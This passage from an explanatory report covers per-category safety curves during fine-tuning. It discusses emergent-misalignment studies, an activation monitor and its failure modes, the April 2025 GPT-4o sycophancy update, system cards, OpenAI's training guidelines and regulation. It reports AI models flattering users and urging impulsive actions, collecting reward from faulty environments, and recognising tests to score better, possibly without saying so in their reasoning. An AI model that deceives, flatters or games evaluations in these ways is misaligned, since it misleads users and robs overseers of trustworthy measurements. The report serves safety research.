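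Even a gap that really is near zero may depend on the prompt. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, such as one telling the model to be evil. With these prompts, 43% to 48% of the early-stopped Qwen3-235B's completions were misaligned, against 52% to 53% for the fully trained model and 21% to 27% for the secure copy, so early stopping had mostly hidden the problem. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the "evil" prompt produced 45% misaligned completions from the early-stopped model, 74% from the fully trained one and 36% from the secure copy.

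OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give access to intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### Does one score give warning of another?

Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with misconceptions. Five runs lost both alignment and truthfulness, which allows a rough test of whether a fall in one score gives warning of a fall in the other. If truthfulness is the warning signal, the lead time is roughly the last safe step for alignment minus the last safe step for truthfulness.

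| Run | Last safe step, alignment | Last safe step, truthfulness | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 36 | −24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, second seed | 28 | 32 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 3 | +33 |

Of the seven misaligned runs, the alarm would have come early in one, at the same time or late in four, and not at all in two. It would also have sounded in at least seven runs that never showed significant misalignment. Truthfulness failed in more runs, but where both scores fell, it usually didn't fall first. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that it should, because it is closer to the training task of writing insecure code without saying so. The timings come from the same p-value rule, so some of the differences could reflect the precision of the two tests. The results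 still support keeping separate curves, since either score alone would have missed some of the affected runs.

Early stopping is also much less effective when the training data are close to the harm. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the same 240 sentences. For 11 of them, the last safe checkpoint came within the first four steps, when training loss had fallen by an average of only 39% of its eventual drop. The twelfth had no safe checkpoint. A team that tested every five steps would have found harm at its first test.

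### Trait-space monitoring, step by step

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho et al., 2026) presents a four-step method for looking for signs of misalignment in a model's internal activity.

1. Before fine-tuning, find a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept human correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, five system prompts call for it and five call for its opposite, and each prompt goes with the same 30 questions. The direction d is the model's average activation at one chosen layer under the first five prompts minus the average under the other five, scaled to length 1.
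2. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average its activations at the last token of the prompt. If h(k) is this average at step k, the model has moved along a trait by (h(k) − h(0))·d. Dividing by the length of h(0) makes different models comparable.
3. Feed the seven numbers to a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to estimate the share of misaligned answers that the checkpoint would give. Each language model has its own forest, fitted to earlier runs whose checkpoints have behavioural scores.
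4. Sound the alarm if the estimate is above 6%.

Each check takes little compute because the language model doesn't have to write any answers in the second step. Most of the compute goes to the behavioural scoring for the third step, which a team can reuse across similar runs.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted the forests to 624 checkpoints from runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics and a mixture with some harmful compliance, then tested them on 468 checkpoints from runs on three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The four language models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The monitor missed four of the 217 harmful test checkpoints (1.8%) and gave five false alarms on the other 251 (2.0%).

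The table compares this with monitors that used other signals on the same checkpoints.

| Signal | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Movement along the main direction of change | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total movement, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

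Training loss missed nearly half the harmful checkpoints, so a team can't rely on it alone. The choice of directions also matters. Seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality missed 36.9%, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

### Why the monitor detects onset more than it predicts it

In the 24 test runs that became harmful, the alarm sounded before the measured crossing in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The mean lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Checkpoints were ten steps apart and lead times ranged from −10 to +20 steps, so three of the early alarms must have come ten steps before the crossing and one 20 steps before, while all four late alarms came ten steps after it.

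That pattern accounts for every error in the headline rates. The five false alarms were early alarms and the four missed detections were late ones, each off by one or two checkpoints. The monitor flagged every run that became harmful and none of the 12 that stayed harmless.

The lead time is short because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the forest to estimate the current share of misaligned answers from the current activations. If its estimates were perfect, every alarm would coincide with the crossing and the lead time would be zero. The four early alarms occurred because the estimates were too high. To give 20 steps of warning, a monitor would have to be trained to estimate the share of misaligned answers 20 steps later. That could work only if the activations begin to change before the behaviour does. There is little sign of this in these runs, though a lead of a few steps could be hidden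 between checkpoints.

The checkpoint at which the behavioural score crosses 6% is also uncertain. Each checkpoint's score comes from 72 questions with one answer each, so it takes about five misaligned answers to cross the threshold. If every question were equally risky, a model with a true rate of 4% would cross it by chance 16% of the time, and one with a true rate of 8% would stay below it 31% of the time. A lead or lag of one checkpoint may therefore be due to noise in the measured crossing.

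The false-alarm rate is low partly because many of the checkpoints were easy cases. Of the 251 harmless checkpoints, 156 came from the number-sequence runs, which never became harmful in these models. The other 95, where a warning would be most useful, came from runs that did. All five false alarms were among those 95, a rate of 5.3%.

Even without lead time, Nghiem and colleagues recommend the monitor as a screen for deciding when to run full behavioural tests, since it takes little compute. For stratified curves, a team could score every stratum at widely spaced checkpoints and add tests whenever the monitor flags a problem.

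### Where the monitor fails

Nghiem and colleagues trained models on stories about extreme sports to check that the monitor responds to harmful content and not to fine-tuning in general. They trained one copy of each model on reckless stories and another on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. The harmless training also moved the activations far, up to 72% as far as harmful training in one model, but it set off few alarms. Overall, the monitor missed 6.2% of the harmful checkpoints and gave false alarms on 0.9% of the others. It did much worse on Qwen 2.5 7B, where it missed four of the eight harmful checkpoints.

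Changes to the training setup caused larger failures:

- On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a monitor fitted to the smaller models missed all 55 harmful checkpoints. Refitting it to the larger model's own runs cut this to nine. On Phi-4, another model of that size, the original monitor missed none.
- The main tests updated only small added matrices called adapters. When training updated all the weights, the monitor missed 21.7% of harmful checkpoints. The activations had moved nearly as far as they would go within ten steps, so one checkpoint every ten steps was too few to follow the change.
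- When the starting model was already misaligned, the alarm never sounded. The method measures movement from the start, so it treats that model as normal.

The last failure matters most for fine-tuning in stages, because a monitor that restarts at each stage could miss harm carried over from the previous one. A behavioural curve that runs across all stages avoids this problem.

### Why the two studies disagree about small models

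Schreiber and Goldstein report consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, while Nghiem and colleagues found it repeatedly in models with 7 to 9 billion. Much of the disagreement comes from the training data, since the first result is for models trained on insecure code and most of the harmful runs in the second study used bad advice. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, they found misalignment in every one, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither study found clear misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B trained on insecure code. One found gaps of about 0.2 points, too small to be significant, and in the other, 4% of the model's answers were misaligned, below the 6% threshold.

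The two studies also define harm differently. Nghiem and colleagues compare each model with a fixed threshold, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the score of a copy trained on harmless data. In the trait-space study, Mistral 7B crossed 6% at nine checkpoints while training on ordinary school mathematics. Subtraction would remove this kind of general damage from the score. That suits a study of insecure code's effects, but users would encounter the damage whatever its cause, so a team deciding whether to release a model should look at the unsubtracted score.

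Model size still seems to matter, since larger models had larger gaps in Schreiber and Goldstein's results. The correlation between size and gap was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice, but the code figure comes from 13 models and depends heavily on the few largest. It would be unwise to treat a model as safe because it is small, especially if the training data contain advice.

### Personas, behavioural phases and weight changes

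Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that becomes more active in misaligned models. They call it the "toxic persona" feature because in ordinary text it activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better, so it probably helps cause the misalignment.

They then trained separate models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore responded at a lower share of bad data than misalignment did, but this doesn't show that it responds earlier in training, because each model had finished training when the team tested it. The model trained on 5% bad data never became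 measurably misaligned, so an alarm on it would be false by the definitions above, though it might still be a useful reason to inspect the data. In another experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems also scored zero for misalignment but had a more active feature, and other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

The probe that Cao and colleagues used on refusal may come closer to an early signal. Most of the internal change came before most of the rise in harmful compliance, though compliance was already rising by then.

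Style may also change before alignment does. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, a 2025 study by Arnold and Lörch divided emergent misalignment into behavioural phases. Changes in style and persona peaked first. Alignment worsened last, and its decline accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. A curve tracking the model's tone might therefore give some early warning. However, harmless fine-tuning also changes tone, so a team would need to know how often the curve would raise false alarms.

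A 2025 method by Fierro and Roger, also summarised by Schreiber and Goldstein, measures the cosine similarity between the change in a model's weights so far and a direction known to produce misalignment. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The method detected emergent misalignment during training without any behavioural test, but only in 7-billion-parameter models. It also needs a misalignment direction in advance, so it may miss a new kind of harm.

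Another weight signal detects sudden turns in the path of training, without needing a known direction for comparison. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested it on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. For each step t, they drew one line from the adapter weights at t to those at t − 5 and another to those at t + 5. The cosine between the lines is −1 if training is moving straight ahead and +1 if it has turned back on itself. The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't coincide with the onset of misalignment. Later phases had many peaks, whether the model was getting better or worse. Spikes in gradient size were no more reliable.

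This negative result comes from one model, and the paper appears to compare turning points from a run with a very small adapter to misalignment scores from a run with larger adapters. The result is evidence against using turning points as an alarm, but it is only weak evidence about Fierro and Roger's method, which measures something else. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a related objection, that an earlier paper using similarity between successive adapter checkpoints showed only a correlation and gave no baseline for what chance would produce.

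Rao and colleagues also found that a difference in answer length can make a behavioural curve change suddenly. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted further risky training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. A team that sees a sharp change at a switch between datasets should check for differences in length and format before treating it as a change in values.

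### Opposite trends across models of different sizes

*U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) used separate curves for easy and hard questions to forecast a sudden rise in accuracy. Its curves run across finished models of increasing scale, not across the steps of one training run. The study examined 56 models on multiple-choice tests where accuracy stays flat as training compute grows and then rises sharply. It scored each question by −(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives to the right choice, counting only the available choices. This score changes smoothly even when the model's top choice stays the same.

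Researchers divided the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, into ten groups by difficulty. As compute grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. Among the smaller models the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average hardly moved. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions began their second rise.

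One hard question is about where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of 18% to the right choice and 29% to the choice that would be right without the "doesn't". A somewhat better model may get the physics right but miss the negation, which would explain why scores on such questions fall before they rise.

The forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the point where accuracy takes off.

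1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Fit one curve to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's, as functions of the logarithm of training compute, and extend both to larger models.
3. Average the two curves to forecast the overall score.
4. Convert the forecast into accuracy, using the nearly linear relation between the two among the smaller models.

On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while the usual method of fitting one S-shaped curve to overall accuracy did not. On an arithmetic test, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

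The success is partly hindsight, because Wu and Lo picked the take-off point by looking at the full results and chose the shapes of the curves after seeing the trends. They also used the same smaller models' scores to sort the questions and then to fit the trends. Regression to the mean could therefore make larger models seem to improve on the hard questions, but it can't explain why they also improved on the easy ones. Sorting the questions with half of the smaller models and fitting the curves to the other half would show how much of the pattern remains.

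A version for fine-tuning would replace compute with training steps and would need a smooth score for harmful behaviour, such as the probability the model gives to a harmful answer. Checkpoints from a single run are much more alike than 56 separate models, so an accidental feature of that run could look like a trend. A team would have to fit the forecast on some runs and test it on others, as Nghiem and colleagues did with their monitor.

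## Observation of laboratories: what their training records and reports show

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers trained to study them. The companies behind the most widely used assistants publish much less about what happens during training. One of the few detailed accounts of an alignment update that went wrong is about GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used in early 2025.

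### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

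The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several weighted reward signals. This time it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that separates the causes.

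Before release, the offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The only doubts came from expert testers, who talk to each candidate model. Some felt the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about changes in tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

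No deployment test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. It therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague unease among its testers, and it went ahead with the release, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

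Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

### What a sycophancy stratum could have shown

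Dividing the existing results more finely would probably not have been enough. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a separate curve for personal advice, scored by those ratings, would have risen as the advice got worse. Sorting prompts by the user's intent would not have helped either. Someone who asks whether to quit a job has no harmful intent, and safety tests on benign prompts usually measure needless refusals, so a model that agrees with everything would score very well.

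A useful stratum would have needed its own score. One way to build that score is to have the model judge the same business plan twice, once for a user who says they wrote it and once for a user who says a rival did. The score is the share of these pairs in which the verdict shifts to please the user. A team could measure this on GPT-4o before the update, at checkpoints during reinforcement learning and on the final candidate.

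It would matter which model the team tested, because OpenAI tries out many adjustments separately before combining them. Suppose the old model shifts its verdict in 10% of 200 pairs, and each of three adjustments raises that rate by three percentage points. If each adjustment makes the model start shifting on 6% of the pairs and stop shifting on 3%, the paired standard error is 2.1 points, so each rise could easily be noise and all three adjustments could pass when tested separately. If the effects add up, the combined model is nine points worse. With 12% of pairs starting to shift and 3% stopping, the standard error is 2.7 points, so the rise is now clear and the combined model could fail the same test.

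Such a curve might also have strengthened the testers' case, since a number is harder to dismiss than a sense that something is off. But OpenAI would still have had to decide how much extra flattery was too much, and whether a bad result on one stratum should outweigh good results on the others.

The test could also have missed the problem. Prompts about business plans would not show whether the model encourages someone's anger at a relative. Short test conversations with no history would not show the effect of memory, which OpenAI says made sycophancy worse in some cases. Even a broad test can miss a narrow change, as Bhalla and colleagues found when Llama began to praise users more for muddled physics questions. A sycophancy stratum therefore needs several kinds of prompt, and testers should keep reading the answers.

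### What current system cards separate

A system card is the report on abilities and risks that a laboratory publishes with a new model. Recent cards divide safety results mostly by the laboratory's list of risks, and they tend to compare one release with the next.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are a single model released in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos in those fields. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) outlines their system card, which has separate sections on biological threats, cybersecurity, harmlessness and agentic safety. The agentic safety section covers tasks the model carries out with tools, with separate headings for influence campaigns and for prompt injection, in which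 someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also covers two forms of one model with different safeguards.

A training curve for risk depends on whether the model is measured with or without its safeguards. Suppose the underlying model answers 10% of dangerous biology requests, and a safeguard blocks 95% of those answers. Users then receive a dangerous answer to 0.5% of the requests. If further training doubles the underlying rate to 20%, the rate for users rises only to 1%. The rate for users describes the risk to the public, but a team that wants to know what training did to the model has to measure it without the safeguard.

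OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra, the forerunner of GPT-6.2 Astra, come closer to separating performance by risk and difficulty. In its safety overview, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests drawn from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. It reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. It also reports improvements in high-severity cases where the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request, and more consistent limits for users under 18. OpenAI describes these gains in words and doesn't give the number of prompts or an uncertainty interval for each group. Readers would need both to tell how much worse the model could have become in a small group without anyone noticing.

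OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. Like the unseen benchmarks for Tülu 3, these tests could not have influenced choices made during training, so they are better evidence that good behaviour extends to new situations.

Google's model cards are shorter by design. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which predates Gemini 4, describes its purpose as giving essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. Google DeepMind may update a card with new evaluations when it revises the model.

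Olmo 3 is different because outsiders can score its published checkpoints on their own prompts, as Bhalla and colleagues did when they found the loss of refusal after preference training.

| Release | How the published safety results are divided | What they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | By risk area, such as biology, cybersecurity and agentic tasks | The alignment section updates an earlier risk assessment |
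| GPT-6 Astra | Harmful and harmless requests, agentic tasks, high-severity cases, users under 18, and a set of challenging requests | GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Safety performance, beside limitations and mitigations | The released model, with possible updates |
| Olmo 3 | A safety average, beside scores for other skills | Checkpoints after successive training stages |

Comparing two releases can show that a category got worse, but it gives little evidence of why. OpenAI could have changed the base model, the fine-tuning data, the graders or all of them between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Comparing the Olmo 3 checkpoints narrows the cause to one stage. But two checkpoints can't show when the decline began within that stage, or reveal a drop in safety that recovered before the stage ended.

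### A published curve: OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a curve showing how well its base models, before any fine-tuning, predict a fixed held-out set of code from its own codebase. Laboratories usually keep such curves private. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes this measure as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

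The measure is log-perplexity, another name for held-out loss, so lower is better. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it measures next-token prediction, not task success, although it has tracked perceived real-world performance well.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 and leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Annual growth in the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the right token therefore rose from about 2% to about 17%.

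This is a useful record of progress in pretraining, but it is an aggregate curve. It has one point per finished model, so it doesn't show how any single run progressed. It also weights every token equally, so a better prediction of a closing bracket can offset a worse prediction of a difficult step in a program. OpenAI could divide the same tokens by programming language, or by how poorly an older model predicted them, to learn whether the recent acceleration is general.

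The long flat stretch in the middle of the curve shows how much the average can leave out. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had nearly the same loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5. The curve doesn't measure that work. If OpenAI changes only a model's post-training, for example to make it less sycophantic, the base model's loss stays the same.

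Mowshowitz also raises the problem of tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for this. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, so that each has a total loss of 600 nats. If the first model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's cuts it into 900, their average losses per token are 0.60 and 0.67. The second model looks worse by about as much as OpenAI's models used to improve in three years, though its predictions are equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference.

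OpenAI also concedes that its held-out set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. Noise of 0.02 from a small set would hide a year of progress before 2026 but only about seven weeks of the progress since. Noise could therefore obscure what happened in the earlier period, but it would not produce the steep fall that followed, provided the fall continues.

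Mowshowitz argues that other laboratories should publish the same measure, even if the numbers can't be compared between companies at first, because the path within one family of models matters most. Alignment scores depend on the grader, just as loss depends on the tokenizer, so they may not be comparable between laboratories either. Each laboratory could still keep its own grader fixed and publish how its scores change in each stratum.

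### OpenAI's guidelines for evaluation during training

Two months before it published the loss record, OpenAI released *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), which calls for structured safety documentation before a laboratory continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI, where each new level of ability can bring new behaviour.

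*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu (卜) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, details several of the measures, which concern what a team should check while a model trains. People and programs review the training data. The team tunes its graders and uses AI agents to find and repair faulty training environments, in which a model could collect reward without doing the task. It also tracks whether the model notices it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time.

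The guidelines call for monitors with high recall, meaning that they should miss very little. When misbehaviour is rare, such monitors can raise far more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose the model misbehaves in 100 of a million training episodes, and a monitor catches 99% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The automatic pause can work only if someone first sorts the alerts so that the high-priority ones are few and mostly real.

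These monitors track what the model does on its training tasks. A held-out curve would show how the same training changes the model's behaviour elsewhere, such as its answers to people asking for personal advice. None of the measures Bu lists is a held-out score for each topic or level of risk. The review of training environments may prevent some problems that such a score would later detect, but a model can also learn bad habits from tasks that have nothing wrong with them.

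OpenAI also wants to keep unalterable transcripts from training, evaluation and internal use, which would make stratified curves easier to produce after the fact. If the team later discovers a new kind of failure, it could search old transcripts to see when the failure began. To test for the failure on new prompts, the team would also need the old checkpoints.

After a serious incident, the guidelines call for experiments to find the cause, either by retraining without a suspected ingredient or by resampling the model's answers. OpenAI would then publish its findings. The account of GPT-4o included no retraining experiment, which could have shown whether the thumbs-up signal caused the sycophancy on its own or only in combination with the other changes.

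OpenAI is still putting these guidelines into practice and expects to revise them. OpenAI's later overview, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), lists containment in sandboxes as the main protection during research and places alignment testing at the next stage, when staff begin to use the model. Testing at that stage can still stop a release, but it can't show the team which part of the training to undo unless someone has kept earlier checkpoints and scores them.

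### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI tracks whether models notice tests because it has evidence that models think about tests more as training goes on. An OpenAI study, also published by Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, looked for "metagaming" in the written reasoning of o3 and newer models. Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model playing a company's assistant might start to consider how a grader will score its reply. Metagaming became more common over some stretches of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, and the increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

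The result is one of the closest things to a stratified alignment record from a laboratory that keeps its checkpoints private, because it tracks a behaviour through training and separates the results by kind of task. However, metagaming is a kind of reasoning, and it may not change what the model does. A model can also reason about grading during ordinary use, so metagaming does not prove that the model has correctly identified a test.

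If recognition does change behaviour, it can raise a safety curve by itself. Let q be the share of test prompts that the model recognises as tests, s₁ its safety score on those and s₀ its score on the rest. The measured score is

s = q·s₁ + (1−q)·s₀.

Suppose the model answers safely 98% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% of the time when it does not. If recognition rises from 10% to 60% during training, the measured score rises from 81.8% to 90.8%, but the model is no safer in real use, where few requests look like tests. Even if the rate of safe answers on unrecognised prompts fell to 76% by the end of training, the measured score would still rise to 89.2%.

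Recognition could also lower a score. A model that classifies a scenario as fictional may treat playing along as harmless, and its answers would then look more dangerous than its behaviour in a real case. Whether recognition raises or lowers a score probably depends on what training has rewarded, and a team can't assume that the effect is the same for every stratum.

Dividing the test set helps only partly, because some prompts look more like tests than others. Blunt requests for weapon instructions are rare in ordinary use, so a model may recognise them as tests sooner than it would an ambiguous chemistry question. The weapons curve could then climb while the chemistry curve stays flat, and a team might wrongly conclude that its training works better on weapons.

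Scoring only the answers in which the model's reasoning never mentions a test can also mislead, if the team pools different kinds of prompt. For example, a model might handle blunt prompts safely 95% of the time and subtle ones 60% of the time. With 100 prompts of each kind, the average is 77.5% before the model recognises any tests. If it later recognises 80 of the blunt prompts and 20 of the subtle ones, the 100 left to score are mostly subtle and average 67%, even though the model handles each kind as safely as before. Scoring blunt and subtle prompts separately avoids this error.

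The check also relies on the model writing down what it has noticed, so the system card for GPT-6 Astra uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for what appears in the written reasoning. If training discourages a model from mentioning graders, the visible rate could fall while the model still recognises just as many tests. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results and warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

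A better comparison uses two versions of the same stratum, one with prompts written for the test and one with similar requests from real users. OpenAI already takes some of its challenging prompts from real use. If the score on written prompts rises over several checkpoints but the score on real requests does not, recognition of test prompts is one likely explanation, though the written prompts might also be easier. If both scores rise, the improvement is more likely to be genuine.

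## Reporting proposals: what a published set of stratified curves would contain

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, the model card, with each model. It would report scores separately for different groups of people and conditions, so that readers could see errors that fall mainly on some of them. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists the card's nine sections, one of which gives results for each factor and for combinations of factors. For the smile detector in the original proposal, these could include error rates for women, for older people, and for older women.

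Developers adopted model cards more readily than they reported results by subgroup. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards and found that their evaluation sections tended to give aggregate scores for whole test sets. It contrasts this with medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results by sex, race and age.

A proposed card for medical AI, in *Benchmarking bias* (2023), gives each subgroup's gap from the overall score:

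ΔM = M(subgroup) − M(overall).

The gap between a stratum's score and the overall score understates the difference between that stratum and the rest of the test set, because the overall score includes the stratum. If the stratum makes up a share w of the test set, the gap is (1 − w) times that difference. A stratum that holds 40% of the prompts and scores 20 points below the rest therefore shows a gap of only 12 points. The gap can also close during training because the other strata got worse. A training record should therefore give each stratum's own score, with the gap as a supplement at most.

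### What the law requires

In July 2025, the European Commission released the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents*.

The code calls for evaluation throughout a model's life, including lighter tests during training at trigger points that developers define themselves, such as a stage of development or an amount of training compute. But developers send the main report to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only in some cases. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers submit this report before release and update it as risks change, and that it covers risk analysis, mitigations, the model's behaviour and external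 evaluations. The code doesn't call for a separate curve for each harm category.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) mainly covers the release of models. Its stated intent is more transparency, and an analysis for the California State Assembly calls its approach "very light-touch". According to Brookings, a developer must publish a transparency report before releasing or modifying a frontier model. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

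Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to CalMatters. These summaries can cover a model before its release, but a checkpoint in the middle of fine-tuning may have no users, even internal ones. The law also limits catastrophic risk to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a curve for self-harm advice or sycophancy would fall outside that definition.

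### A format for one training run

None of these proposals or laws describes a full record of stratified curves. The format suggested below combines parts of them with the measurement and statistical methods from earlier sections. No laboratory or regulator has adopted it as a standard.

Before training starts, the developer writes and dates a plan that sets out:

1. the definition of each stratum, the source and number of its prompts, and an example that is safe to print;
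2. the checkpoints to score, including the starting model, and the number of answers per prompt;
3. what counts as a failure in each stratum, the highest failure rate acceptable at release, and the rise that will set off an alarm;
4. the grader's version and instructions, with the share of failures it catches and the share of good answers it wrongly flags in each stratum;
5. who decides what to do after an alarm.

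The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan and the prompts on the same day. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. It lets a reviewer confirm later that the developer fixed the strata and thresholds in advance, without revealing the prompts. It can't prove that the developer kept the prompts out of training.

After the run, the developer publishes every planned curve with its intervals, including those that showed no change. The report should also include a log of the alarms, with each retest result and the decision that followed. If the team adds a stratum during the run, it records the date and scores the earlier checkpoints on that stratum too.

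The worst stratum should appear beside the average, but it isn't always the one with the highest failure rate. A 2% rate of weapon instructions is more serious than a 10% rate of needless refusals. One solution is to divide each stratum's failure rate by the highest rate the plan allows for that stratum, and report the stratum with the largest ratio.

The allowed rates could also depend on the model's capabilities. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed assessing systemic risk with capability triggers and safety benchmarks together. In a training plan, this might mean allowing fewer harmful answers about biology once the model passes a set score on biology tasks, because its harmful answers would then be more useful to an attacker.

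### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a model with DPO and plans to score it at the start and after 100, 200 and 300 steps, with one answer per prompt. A failure is a needless refusal in the first two strata and a harmful answer in the other two. After an alarm at step 200, the team goes back to step 100 and continues with different data.

| Stratum | Prompts | Highest rate allowed | Start | Step 100 | Step 200, first try | Step 200, second try | Step 300 |
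|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 1,000 | 5% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
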